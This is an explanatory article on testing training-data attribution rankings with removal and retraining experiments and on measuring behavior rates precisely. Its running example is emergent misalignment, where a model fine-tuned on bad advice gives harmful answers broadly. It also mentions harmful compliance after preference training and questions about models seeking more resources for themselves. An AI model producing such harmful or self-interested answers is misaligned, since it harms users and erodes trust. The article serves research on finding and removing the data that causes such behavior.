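# Testing whether top-ranked training documents really drive a model's behavior rate

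## What a ranking of training documents claims about a behavior

Training data attribution traces what a model does back to the data that trained it. Given a language model and a behavior it shows, an attribution method usually gives every training document a score and ranks the documents by score. The documents at the top supposedly contributed most to the behavior. Researchers use these rankings to find out why a model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, and to decide which documents to drop before training the next version.

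A ranking of the training documents behind a behavior implies that the model would behave differently if it had been trained without the top-ranked documents. Retraining the model without each document in turn would test this, but as Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) points out, that would be prohibitively expensive. Most practical methods therefore estimate the effect from a single trained model, and the estimate can be wrong.

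A document is something different at each stage of training. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, a document is a stretch of that text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the training, it is a prompt paired with an example answer. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it is a preference pair, meaning a prompt with two answers, and training pushes the model towards the accepted answer and away from the rejected one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the compute and memory needed for either kind of fine-tuning. It keeps the model's original weights (the numbers that determine its output) fixed and trains only some small matrices added to them.

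### The behavior rate

The behavior rate is the share of sampled answers to a set of prompts that show a given behavior. The running example here is the share of answers that a judge, usually a second language model following written instructions, marks as harmful.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how often a model gave harmful answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions and sampled 10 answers to each. Many of the questions had nothing to do with careers, such as what to do about a pan of burning oil or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each answer from 0 to 9 for agreement with human values, and scores below 3 counted as harmful. The rate of harmful answers rose from under 5% before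 fine-tuning to about 45% afterwards, or roughly 200 of the 440 answers. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad data to broad bad behavior emergent misalignment. With 440 answers per model, small differences in the rate between two models may be due to chance.

All 5,900 examples contain bad advice. A ranking of them implies that some did more than others to produce the 45%.

### A stand-in with a gradient

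Estimating a document's effect on a behavior without retraining requires a gradient, the list of slopes that describes how the behavior responds to a small change in each weight. A counted rate has no useful gradient because each answer either falls below the judge's threshold or doesn't, so a small change in the weights either leaves the count the same or makes it jump by one. The underlying probability of a harmful answer does vary smoothly with the weights, but computing it exactly would require summing over every answer the model could write.

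So the researcher chooses a measurement function, written f(θ), where θ stands for all the weights. It is a differentiable quantity that ought to rise and fall with the behavior rate. One common choice is the mean log-likelihood of answers that show the behavior:

f(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ)

Here xⱼ is a question, yⱼ is a harmful answer to it, Tⱼ is the number of tokens in that answer, and M is the number of question-answer pairs. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same form for abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They built f from 300 such questions, kept separate from the training data and the evaluation questions.

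The trouble with this choice is that a harmful answer is other things too. It is in English and it is advice, and a document that teaches a model to write English advice will raise f even if there is nothing harmful in it. Paulo and colleagues avoided this by sampling answers from the fine-tuned model and weighting each one by the judge's score, centered within its question:

f(θ) = Σ_q Σ_k (s_qk − s̄_q) log p(y_qk | x_q, θ)

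In this formula, s_qk is the harmfulness score of the k-th answer to question q, and s̄_q is the average score of all the answers to that question. Their judge gave high scores to good answers, so the sign has to flip for f to rise with harm. Suppose instead that the judge gives four harmful answers a score of 1 and six harmless ones a score of 0. The average is 0.4, so each harmful answer gets a weight of +0.6 and each harmless one −0.4. The weights add up to zero, so whatever all ten answers have in common largely cancels. A question whose ten answers all get the same score contributes nothing to f, even when all ten are harmful.

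The weighting comes from the policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the slope of an average reward from samples. With scores of 0 and 1, the average reward is the behavior rate, so this f follows the rate more closely than a likelihood does, at least for very small changes in the model's weights. *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used policy gradients to select training data.

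### The influence score

Influence functions are an old technique from robust statistics, the study of how far an estimate depends on individual data points. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimize the mean loss over N documents,

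J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

where the loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document z. Now add a little extra weight ε on one document, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ). The minimum shifts to a new point θ(ε), and at any minimum the slope is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

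H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the mean loss curves in each direction. The chain rule carries the shift in the weights over to f:

**I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)**

The influence score of a document z on f is −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z). Training on z moves the weights in the direction −∇ℓ(z). Multiplying by H⁻¹ enlarges this movement in directions where the total loss is flat and shrinks it where the loss rises steeply, because moving the weights there would increase the loss on other documents. The dot product with ∇f gives the resulting change in f. A positive score means that giving z more weight in training raises f.

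Deleting z means setting ε = −1/N, because every document has weight 1/N in J. The predicted change in f is then −I(z)/N. With N = 1,000 and I(z) = 40, removing z should lower f by 0.04. A document with a score of −40 works against the behavior, so removing it should raise f by 0.04. If f is the mean log-likelihood, a drop of 0.04 means that the tokens of the harmful answers lose about 4% of their probability on average.

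Anyone using someone else's ranking should check its sign convention. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025), for example, computes influence on the cross-entropy loss of completions, and a loss is a log-likelihood with its sign reversed. If f is the loss on harmful answers, the documents that promote harm have the most negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts an extra minus sign in front of the loss version, so the documents that promote harm have the most positive scores. Someone who confuses the two conventions will delete the documents that suppress the behavior, and its rate will go up.

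The derivation also makes assumptions that are false for large neural networks. Their loss has many minima, so H may have no inverse, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The standard fix is to replace H with G + λI. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, approximates H but has no negative eigenvalues, so adding a small positive number λ (the damping) to its diagonal guarantees an inverse. This replacement changes what the score means.

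### Ways of producing the list

For a model with seven billion weights, G has seven billion rows and as many columns, which makes it too large to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation possible. It approximates each layer's part of G separately, as a product of two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It then keeps the principal directions of this product, re-estimates the curvature along each of them from data, and adds λ to each estimate before inverting. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used it on models of up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. For each behavior, one computes ∇fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹ once and then takes its product with the gradient of each training document. A second behavior needs no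 new inversion of the curvature matrices.

A method that needs less compute leaves out the curvature and ranks documents by the cosine similarity between their gradient and that of f, with the sign set so that a high score means "raises f". *LESS* (2024) justifies this approach for data selection by considering a single training step. One step on z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the step size, so f changes by about −η∇f·∇ℓ(z). Taking the cosine instead of the plain product discards the lengths of the gradients. This stops documents with very large gradients from crowding the top of the list, but the scores then only order the documents and, even divided by N, don't predict the size of any effect.

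Other rankings use a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, instead of weight gradients. Many behaviors correspond to a direction in these activations. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied why OLMo 2, after DPO, sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. For a prompt that the model answered differently before and after DPO, they fed both answers through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the old answer's average activations from the new answer's. They did the same for each preference pair, accepted minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the first vector, averaged over 150 prompts. Ranking all 378,341 pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method.

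*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects the two families. It starts from the influence formula with a concept's activation as f, then replaces both H and a second matrix, which links the test input to the training input, with the identity matrix. The result is very close to an activation-direction ranking. The fastest version scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. Each replacement loses information, and the derivation gives no bound on how much. Another method has a language model read and grade each document, without using the internals of the model being studied. Rosser and Lee (2026) used this method alongside EK-FAC and activation methods in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*.

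Whatever the method, the output has the same form, and so the same experiment can test it.

### What only an experiment can settle

Even a perfectly computed influence score measures a document's effect on f, not on the behavior rate. For the document with a score of 40, a drop of 0.04 in log-probability per token makes a specific 200-token harmful answer about 3,000 times less likely. But the model may write a slightly different harmful answer instead, and the judge will still mark it as harmful. Wang and colleagues give an equivalent example in programming, where lowering the prediction loss on reference solutions is not the same as raising the share of programs that pass their tests.

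The score is a slope at ε = 0, so it describes a tiny reweighting of a document, whereas deletion is a finite change followed by a new training run. When the curvature is damped, the slope also describes a different procedure from retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that in this procedure the model starts from its finished weights and adjusts to the extra weight on z, while being penalized for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its weights. A model retrained from scratch faces neither penalty. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks. They checked their scores against the penalized procedure and left open how well it captures what happens in training. Luo and colleagues did retrain, with the selected examples deleted or given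 extra weight, and found no consistent relation between the examples' weight and the behavior.

Finally, each score concerns one document, while removal tests delete many at once. With 5,900 examples, removing 20% deletes 1,180. Adding those documents' scores gives a first-order estimate of their combined effect, but Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can shift the weights a long way, which can make such an estimate inaccurate.

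### Needed, or enough

One can test whether a behavior needed the top-ranked documents by retraining the model without them and measuring the rate again (the removal test). One can also test whether those documents are enough to produce the behavior by training a model on them alone (top-only training). People tend to confuse the two questions because "these documents caused it" could mean either, but the answers often differ.

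In Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice dataset, removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate, while training on only a random 5%, about 295 examples, brought the rate slightly above that of the full dataset. When data is this redundant, almost any small subset is enough to produce the behavior, so no particular subset is necessary. A method could rank these documents sensibly, and removing the top-ranked ones could still barely change the rate, because the remaining examples produce the same behavior.

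In Rosser and Lee's experiments on OLMo 3, removing the documents that their methods ranked highest made the model refuse harmful requests less often. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone did not produce refusal, but adding the top-ranked quarter of the documents to the coding data restored it. Other habits, such as presenting both sides of a question, appeared even after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits before fine-tuning and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. If so, whether a set of documents is enough to produce a behavior depends on the starting model, and the same documents might have no effect on another model.

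The influence score is better evidence of whether documents are necessary for a behavior than of whether they are sufficient, because its derivation assumes a small change in document weights, starting from the full dataset. Removing 1% of the documents is a modest change, but training on only the top 5% is a very large one because it removes the other 95%.

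## Measuring the behavior rate precisely enough to see a change

Removal tests often produce small changes. When Paulo and colleagues retrained their model without the top-ranked 20% of the bad career advice, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 45% to about 40%. Whether that drop is meaningful depends on how much the measured rate varies when the training data stays the same. It can vary because the model samples its answers at random, the researcher could have chosen different prompts, the judge makes mistakes, and two training runs on the same documents produce different models. Collecting more answers reduces only the variation from random sampling.

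### Sampled answers

The standard error of a rate p measured on n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. With 44 prompts, 10 answers to each and a rate of 45%, it is √(0.45 × 0.55/440) = 0.024, or 2.4 points. When two models are compared, their squared errors add, so the difference between their rates has a standard error of √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 points. The 95% interval around a measured drop of 5 points then runs from a fall of nearly 12 points to a rise of nearly 2. Even if removing the documents had no effect, about one pair of models in seven would differ by 5 points or more in either direction.

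Collecting more answers reduces the sampling error. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models per arm (a group of models that get the same treatment), which gives 5,280 answers per arm and cuts the sampling error of the difference between arms from 3.4 points to about 1 point (3.4/√12).

It is worth calculating how small an effect the test could detect before any retraining. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, which equals 2.8 standard errors. Counting only the noise from answer sampling, that is 9.4 points with one model per arm and 2.7 points with twelve. The smallest detectable change on the paper's own set of 35 harmful requests was 11 to 23 points, so a null result on that set would not rule out a 5-point effect.

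A researcher can easily check all this by sampling the same model twice and comparing the two samples. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations, using questions about whether a model would expand its own resources. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is what chance predicts. If a researcher's intervals exclude zero much more often than that in same-model comparisons, they are too narrow.

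*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes exactly 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The behavior rate at temperature zero is also a different quantity from the rate users would encounter.

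Other settings, such as whether the model reasons before it answers, matter even more. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can answer with or without reasoning, on medical advice that was 75% harmful. On the self-interest questions, it gave aligned answers 1 percentage point less often than a model trained on correct advice when both reasoned first, and 30 points less often when neither did. A removal test run with reasoning on would have had almost no behavior to remove.

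### The choice of prompts

The formula above assumes that the 440 answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Rates differed widely between the 44 questions in Paulo and colleagues' study and were generally highest for questions about safety. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. Ten answers to one question about a pan of burning oil therefore reveal less about a model than one answer to each of ten questions.

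With m prompts, K answers to each, and a correlation ρ between two answers to the same prompt, the standard error becomes

SE = √( p(1 − p)/(mK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] )

The part in square brackets is the design effect. If ρ is 0.3, which is an assumed value, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the standard error rises from 2.4 points to 2.4 × √3.7, about 4.6. The 440 answers then give the same precision as about 119 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. It corresponds to prompts whose individual rates scatter around 45% with a standard deviation of 27 points. Miller's example of rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives a correlation of 1/3.

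Extra answers to the same prompts barely reduce the standard error. With 44 prompts and 10 answers per prompt, it is 4.6 points. Collecting 100 answers per prompt lowers it only to 4.2, while using 176 prompts with 10 answers each lowers it to 2.3.

The right figure depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling the answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. For a claim about only these 44 prompts, only prediction noise counts, and with ρ = 0.3 it is about 2.0 points, slightly less than the simple formula gives. For a claim about harmful advice in general, the 44 prompts are a sample, so data noise counts too and the 4.6-point figure applies.

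A removal test measures the difference between two arms, and both arms can answer the same prompts. A prompt that draws harmful answers from one model usually draws them from the other too, so much of the variation between prompts cancels. If each arm answered its own 44 prompts, the difference would have a standard error of 6.5 points. Sharing the prompts reduces it to 3.4 points, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' true rates on each prompt. Using twelve models per arm reduces it to about 2.0, but adding more models can't bring it below 1.8, because the effect of the removal varies from prompt to prompt. None of these figures includes the noise between training runs.

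Bootstrapping over prompts estimates the interval without guessing the correlations. Each round draws 44 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each drawn prompt from both arms, and computes the difference in rates. After about 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. If some prompts are paraphrases of each other, each round has to draw whole groups of paraphrases instead of single prompts. Kaplan wrote 30 questions in six wordings each and resampled the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings. Ignoring such groups can greatly understate the uncertainty. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs paired and clustered comparisons of this kind on evaluation results.

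### The judge

A judge that labels borderline answers at random adds noise, but usually not much. When Kaplan's judge scored the same 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them, and its noise accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Someone who wants a narrower interval should therefore spend money on prompts before a better judge.

Systematic errors are more serious because they don't average out. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and e the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured rate is then s·p + e·(1 − p). If s and e are the same in both arms, the measured difference is (s − e) times the true one. On medical advice with known labels, Kaplan's judge marked 77% of the harmful answers as harmful and none of the correct ones. With those rates in both arms, it would shrink a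 true drop of 5 points to 3.9, but it could not create a drop where there was none.

A judge whose errors differ between the arms can make the measured rate change when the true rate hasn't. Suppose the true rate is 45% in both arms, but removing the top-ranked documents makes the model write in a more hedged style, and the judge then catches 70% of harmful answers instead of 77%. The measured rate falls from 34.7% to 31.5% entirely because of the judge. The check against human labels should include answers from both arms, and the labelers should not know which arm an answer came from or how the judge scored it.

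Published checks are often less thorough than this. In Kaplan's blind check, an AI assistant labeled 60 answers and Kaplan labeled 20 of them. Agreement was 96% on answers that took a clear position. This shows that the judge broadly works, but 60 labels are too few to show that its errors are equal across arms. Xiao and Aranguri validated their judge against human labels. Paulo and colleagues compared theirs with a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found a correlation of about 0.9 between the scores. But two models may make the same mistakes, and their scores can correlate highly even if one judge is consistently harsher, which would change the share of answers below a fixed cutoff.

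The cutoff and the judge's instructions are choices too, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows with simulations that more data doesn't remove the error they introduce. As the number of items grows, the confidence interval narrows around a value shifted by the choice of judge and prompt, so it misses the true value increasingly often. The paper cites a re-evaluation in which 31% of hypotheses tested with model-written labels led to wrong conclusions when the labeling model or its prompt changed.

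The remedy is to repeat the scoring under several reasonable choices. Paulo and colleagues tried slightly higher and lower cutoffs, the average score in place of a rate, and a judge prompt without the sentence expressing worry that the model might be harmful. Their results stayed qualitatively the same. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the cutoff from 50 to 90 and found that the misalignment rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning held for all four models. Rescoring stored answers requires no retraining.

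### Differences between training runs

Training puts the documents in a random order, and LoRA fine-tuning also starts some of the added matrices from random values. Retraining on the same documents with a different random seed therefore gives a different model with a different behavior rate.

Suppose the true rates of such models have a standard deviation of 4 points. With one model per arm and 440 answers each, the standard error of the difference is then √(2 × (4² + 2.4²)), or 6.6 points. Sampling 5,280 answers from each model reduces it only to 5.7, but spreading those 5,280 answers over twelve models per arm reduces it to 1.9. With 440 answers per model, a test needs about 14 models per arm to detect a 5-point drop 80% of the time.

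The true spread depends on the setup, and few studies report it. When Kaplan repeated a fine-tune on purely harmful advice with a second seed, aligned answers dropped by 12.4 points, compared with 12.1 for the first seed. At 75% harmful advice, the drop was 2.3 points compared with 1.2. These results are reassuringly close, but the intervals around them were several points wide, and two seeds are too few to estimate a spread well. Kaplan also found that measurements of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a researcher should run both arms on the same server. Paulo and colleagues combined 4 initializations with 3 data orders. If initialization matters much more than order, twelve models built this way give less information than twelve with separate seeds for both, because three models share each initialization.

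A paired design can reduce the noise. The researcher trains one model in each arm with the same initialization and data order, repeats this with other seeds, and averages the differences within pairs. If the paired models' behavior rates have correlation r, pairing multiplies the training-run variance of the estimated difference by 1 − r. With r = 0.5, six pairs give the same training-run variance as twelve unpaired models per arm.

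In a removal test, however, pairing is never exact. Shuffling 4,720 documents with the seed used for the original 5,900 gives an unrelated order, so the full list has to be shuffled first and the removed documents deleted afterward. Even then, every batch contains different documents from its counterpart, and with 16 documents per batch, training ends after 295 steps instead of 369. Small early differences can grow until the correlation r is close to zero. Pairing then has no benefit, and with few seeds it makes a change harder to detect: the mean difference of three pairs has to exceed 4.3 times its standard error to reach the 5% level, compared with 2.8 times for three unpaired models per arm. A single pair with a shared seed shows only what removal did under that seed.

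### Training as a draw from a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) builds this randomness into the definition of influence. It treats training on a dataset D as drawing a model from a probability distribution that depends on D, whereas classical attribution assumes that D determines one trained model. A measurement of the trained model therefore also has a distribution, and a document's influence is the difference between that distribution when the model is trained with the document and when it is trained without it.

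That difference can be measured as mean influence, the change in the average outcome; variance influence, the change in the spread; or Wasserstein influence, how far one distribution would have to move to become the other, which reflects both changes. These measures can rank documents differently. In a small regression problem, the training example with the largest Wasserstein influence was not the one with the largest mean influence. Removing it shifted the average only modestly but made the outcome much less predictable from run to run. Similarly, removing certain images of handwritten digits was predicted to change the variance of a measurement a lot and its mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

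All these demonstrations use small models, and it is unknown whether such documents are common in language-model training. But the possibility matters for a removal test. If removal leaves the average rate at 45% and doubles the spread between runs, a researcher who trains one model per arm will report a rise or a fall by chance. Training twelve per arm and plotting each model's rate can reveal that the spread grew while the average stayed the same.

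Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that, under the distributional view, influence functions may mispredict the result of removing a single document because the effect is too small to distinguish from the noise. With the spread assumed above, detecting a document that shifts the rate by 0.1 points would take more than 30,000 models per arm. The same noise limits how well any set of scores can correlate with retraining results. One retrained model cannot confirm or refute a ranking unless the change is much larger than the spread between runs.

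They also prove that, under certain conditions, adding the influence-function shift to a trained model's weights approximately samples from the distribution of models trained without the document. One condition is that training has converged to a minimum, which it often hasn't.

The ranking also varies by chance. Scores that Paulo and colleagues computed from models with different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so a document near the edge of the top 20% under one seed may fall outside it under another. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, scored 236 texts for their influence on how a model handles animal-welfare questions, half of them passages from Wikipedia edits by animal advocates, and repeated the training with five data orders. In every run, the ten highest-ranked texts all came from the advocates' edits, but the specific edits varied, and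 the most stable example they describe made the top ten in four of the five runs. Yet their internal check of the scores against models trained on subsets gave a perfect rank correlation in every run. That check evidently misses noise from the seed, so Brazilek and colleagues trust a document's rank only if it recurs across a substantial fraction of seeds. Averaging scores over several trained models before choosing what to remove is a sensible precaution.

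### Separate prompts for ranking and for measuring

The measurement function f used to compute a ranking is built from the model's answers to some prompts. If the researcher then measures the effect of removing top-ranked documents on the same prompts, the result will tend to make the ranking look better than it is. Some documents score highly because they affect how the model answers those particular questions, or even because they affect the particular answers it happened to give, and removing them lowers the rate on those prompts more than on others.

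Paulo and colleagues used the same 44 evaluation questions to rank the training data and to measure the behavior rate. To check whether this mattered, they recomputed the ranking from 22 or 36 of the questions and trained models on successive tenths of the ranked data. The relation between rank and harmful behavior barely changed, but they still measured the rate on all 44 questions, including those used for the ranking. More convincingly, a ranking built only from questions about the model's worldview still predicted harmful answers about safety. The same held for other combinations of categories, with a small advantage when the categories matched. The bias in this study is therefore probably small, though it may not be small elsewhere. Xiao and Aranguri avoided the overlap by building their ranking from 150 generated prompts and measuring the effect on 120 other prompts from real users.

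Choosing what to measure can also introduce selection bias. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior and found a drop of about 18 points in the self-interest category, one of the two with the clearest shifts. On newly written questions for that category, the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when someone picks a category because it showed a large effect, or tries several removal budgets or attribution settings and reports the best result. These choices need their own set of prompts, separate from the set used for the ranking and the set used for the final measurement. Paraphrases of one question belong in the same set, because otherwise the sets are not independent.

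### Harmful answers and incoherent ones

Training on a reduced or altered dataset can damage a model in general, which may change the behavior rate even if the removed or altered documents didn't drive the behavior. The judge in Paulo and colleagues' study had to give every answer a numerical alignment score, even if the answer was garbled. Suppose a model gives 198 harmful answers out of 440 (45%) before the removal and 176 (40%) afterwards, but 44 of the later answers are gibberish, where none were before. Among the 396 answers that make sense, 44% are harmful, so most of the apparent improvement disappears when the gibberish is excluded.

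Dividing by the coherent answers alone can still mislead, because the removal may have turned the harmful answers in particular into gibberish. It is better to have the judge rate coherence separately and to report three shares for each arm: harmful and coherent, harmless and coherent, and incoherent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports misaligned and coherent responses together, using an evaluation from earlier work on emergent misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* also tracks coherence alongside misalignment as the model's activations are pushed further along a misalignment direction.

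Kaplan's judge had one systematic weakness, which was that it assigned a category even to fluent answers that misread the question, for instance by discussing the user's situation when the question was about the model's own behavior. Excluding these answers changed a few marginal results but not the main conclusions. Kaplan also counted separately the cases in which the reasoning model used up its token budget without answering, since a missing answer is neither harmful nor harmless.

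A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers because it refuses nearly everything. Xiao and Aranguri therefore also tested their retrained models on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), IFEval (instruction following), and XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses safe requests that sound dangerous.

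## Removing the top-ranked documents or training only on them

A removal test compares models that differ only in the documents they trained on. The starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which training begins), training recipe, prompts and judge stay the same. Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI ran the removal test and two related designs in their study of bad advice, the main example here.

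### How to run a removal test

In most of the study's experiments, the models were fine-tuned from the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B by training rank-32 LoRA matrices on all the linear layers. Training took one pass through the data in batches of 16, and the learning rate rose for 10 steps and then fell steadily to zero. The retrained models have to start from the same SFT checkpoint, because continuing from the model trained on all 5,900 examples would not undo what it learned from them.

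The ranking comes from a model trained on the full dataset. Paulo and colleagues made one ranking with EK-FAC and another with the cosine similarity between gradients. For both, they computed gradients only for the LoRA weights, because LoRA training changes only those weights.

Removing a few documents may have an effect too weak to see above the noise, while removing many is far from the slight reweighting that an influence score describes. It is best to fix several removal budgets in advance and take all the removed sets from one list, so that each larger set contains the smaller ones. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) did this with GPT-2, removing 50 to 300 blocks of training text in steps of 50. Its random control sets were also nested, because each seed shuffled the training set and dropped the first blocks of the shuffled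 list. The paper compared every attribution method with the same models trained on the full data. This saves training runs, but if those models happen to have an unusually high rate, every method will seem to work.

The models with nothing removed also have to be retrained, because the original model is a poor baseline. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 50 facts that their fine-tuned model answered correctly, removed the documents that each attribution method ranked highest for those facts, and retrained with eight seeds. They also retrained with the same seeds and nothing removed. These control models answered only 86% of the facts correctly on average, because the facts were chosen from those that one particular model happened to get right. Compared with the original model, a removal that did nothing would have appeared to lower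 accuracy by 14 points. A behavior rate can drop for the same reason. If a researcher trains several models and investigates the one that gives the most harmful answers, retraining on the same data will probably give a lower rate.

Their way of filling the budget is also useful when each prompt has its own ranking. They went through the facts in turn, taking each fact's next-ranked document and skipping any already taken, until the set reached the budget. Every method therefore removed the same number of documents, and no single fact used up the budget. If the researcher also plans other interventions on the selected documents, such as rewriting them, the selection should stay fixed. Luo and colleagues applied all their interventions to the same 1,600 of 64,000 examples, with one fixed shuffle of the data.

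### Removing the top and the bottom of the list

Removing the top-ranked 20% of the bad career advice lowered the rate of harmful answers from about 45% to about 40%, and removing the bottom-ranked 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. The examples therefore don't all contribute equally, and the ranking is informative at both ends.

It may seem odd that removing bad advice makes a model worse. The influence score explains it. When a set R of documents drops out of the training set, the weight of each remaining document in the mean loss rises from 1/N to 1/(N − |R|). Multiplying these changes in weight by the influence scores and adding them up gives

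Δf ≈ (|R|/N) × (average score of the kept documents − average score of the removed ones)

Removing the bottom-ranked documents can raise f even if they promote the behavior, as long as they promote it less than the others do, because the stronger documents then make up a larger share of the training. Suppose the kept documents have an average score of 0.5 and the removed 20% an average of 0.1. Then f rises by about 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Scores can all be positive if training stopped before it reached a minimum.

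The formula does not explain why removing the bottom-ranked examples changed the rate about twice as much as removing the top-ranked ones. The redundancy described earlier is a plausible reason, since the 4,720 examples left after removing the top are all still bad advice.

Comparing a model trained without the top-ranked documents to one trained without the bottom-ranked documents makes the test more sensitive. The gap of nearly 15 points between the two arms is much easier to detect than a 5-point drop, and anything that affects both arms equally, such as having less data, cancels out. But the 5-point drop is what measures how much safer the model becomes without the worst 20% of its documents. A paper that reports only the gap can make a ranking sound about three times as useful for cleaning data as it is.

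The same pattern appeared in two other datasets of bad advice, about cars and education. All three datasets come from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). EK-FAC produced slightly larger gaps than gradient cosine similarity. Ranking the examples by length or training loss predicted little, so the scores don't just reflect length or difficulty. However, these datasets are narrow and contain only bad advice. Rosser and Lee found that on ordinary fine-tuning data, removing the top-ranked documents generally did no better than removing random ones.

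### Fewer documents mean fewer training steps

Removing documents also shortens training if the number of passes through the data stays the same. A model trained for fewer steps may pick up less of any behavior, so the behavior rate could fall even if the removed documents did not contribute to it. The table shows how large the difference in steps becomes with 5,900 examples and batches of 16.

| Share of documents kept | Documents | Steps in one pass | Passes needed to match full training |
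|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,900 | 369 | 1 |
| 80% | 4,720 | 295 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1,180 | 74 | 5 |
| 10% | 590 | 37 | 10 |
| 5% | 295 | 19 | 20 |
| 1% | 59 | 4 | 100 |

The random-removal arm also trains for 295 steps, and its rate stayed at about 45%, so the shorter training by itself did little here. Paulo and colleagues then tested the effect of shorter training directly by repeating some of the remaining examples until every arm took as many steps as the full run. With 20% removed, this meant showing the model about a quarter of the remaining examples twice. The results hardly changed, and the gap between removing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples stayed about the same in all three datasets.

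Holding the amount of training constant is an older idea. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing training data for image-text models, filtered a pool of 128 million samples down to 30 million or 13 million, but still trained every model on 128 million samples, counting repeats. A model trained on the smallest set saw each sample about ten times. It classified 23.0% of the images in a standard test correctly, compared with 17.6% for a model trained on the unfiltered pool, and the length of training doesn't explain the difference.

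Repetition can also affect the results. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that, for a fixed amount of training, repeating a small, heavily filtered set of text too many times can give a worse model than a single pass through the larger, less filtered set that contains it. Showing the model a quarter of the examples twice is a mild intervention compared with showing it 59 examples a hundred times each, which may lead it to simply memorize them. It is safest to report results both with and without repetition. If they agree, neither the number of steps nor the repetition is likely to explain them; otherwise, the conclusion should apply only to one training recipe.

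The learning-rate schedule also matters. With a 10-step warm-up, a 4-step run ends before the learning rate reaches its maximum, so it trains the model less than the number of documents suggests.

### Training on the top-ranked documents alone

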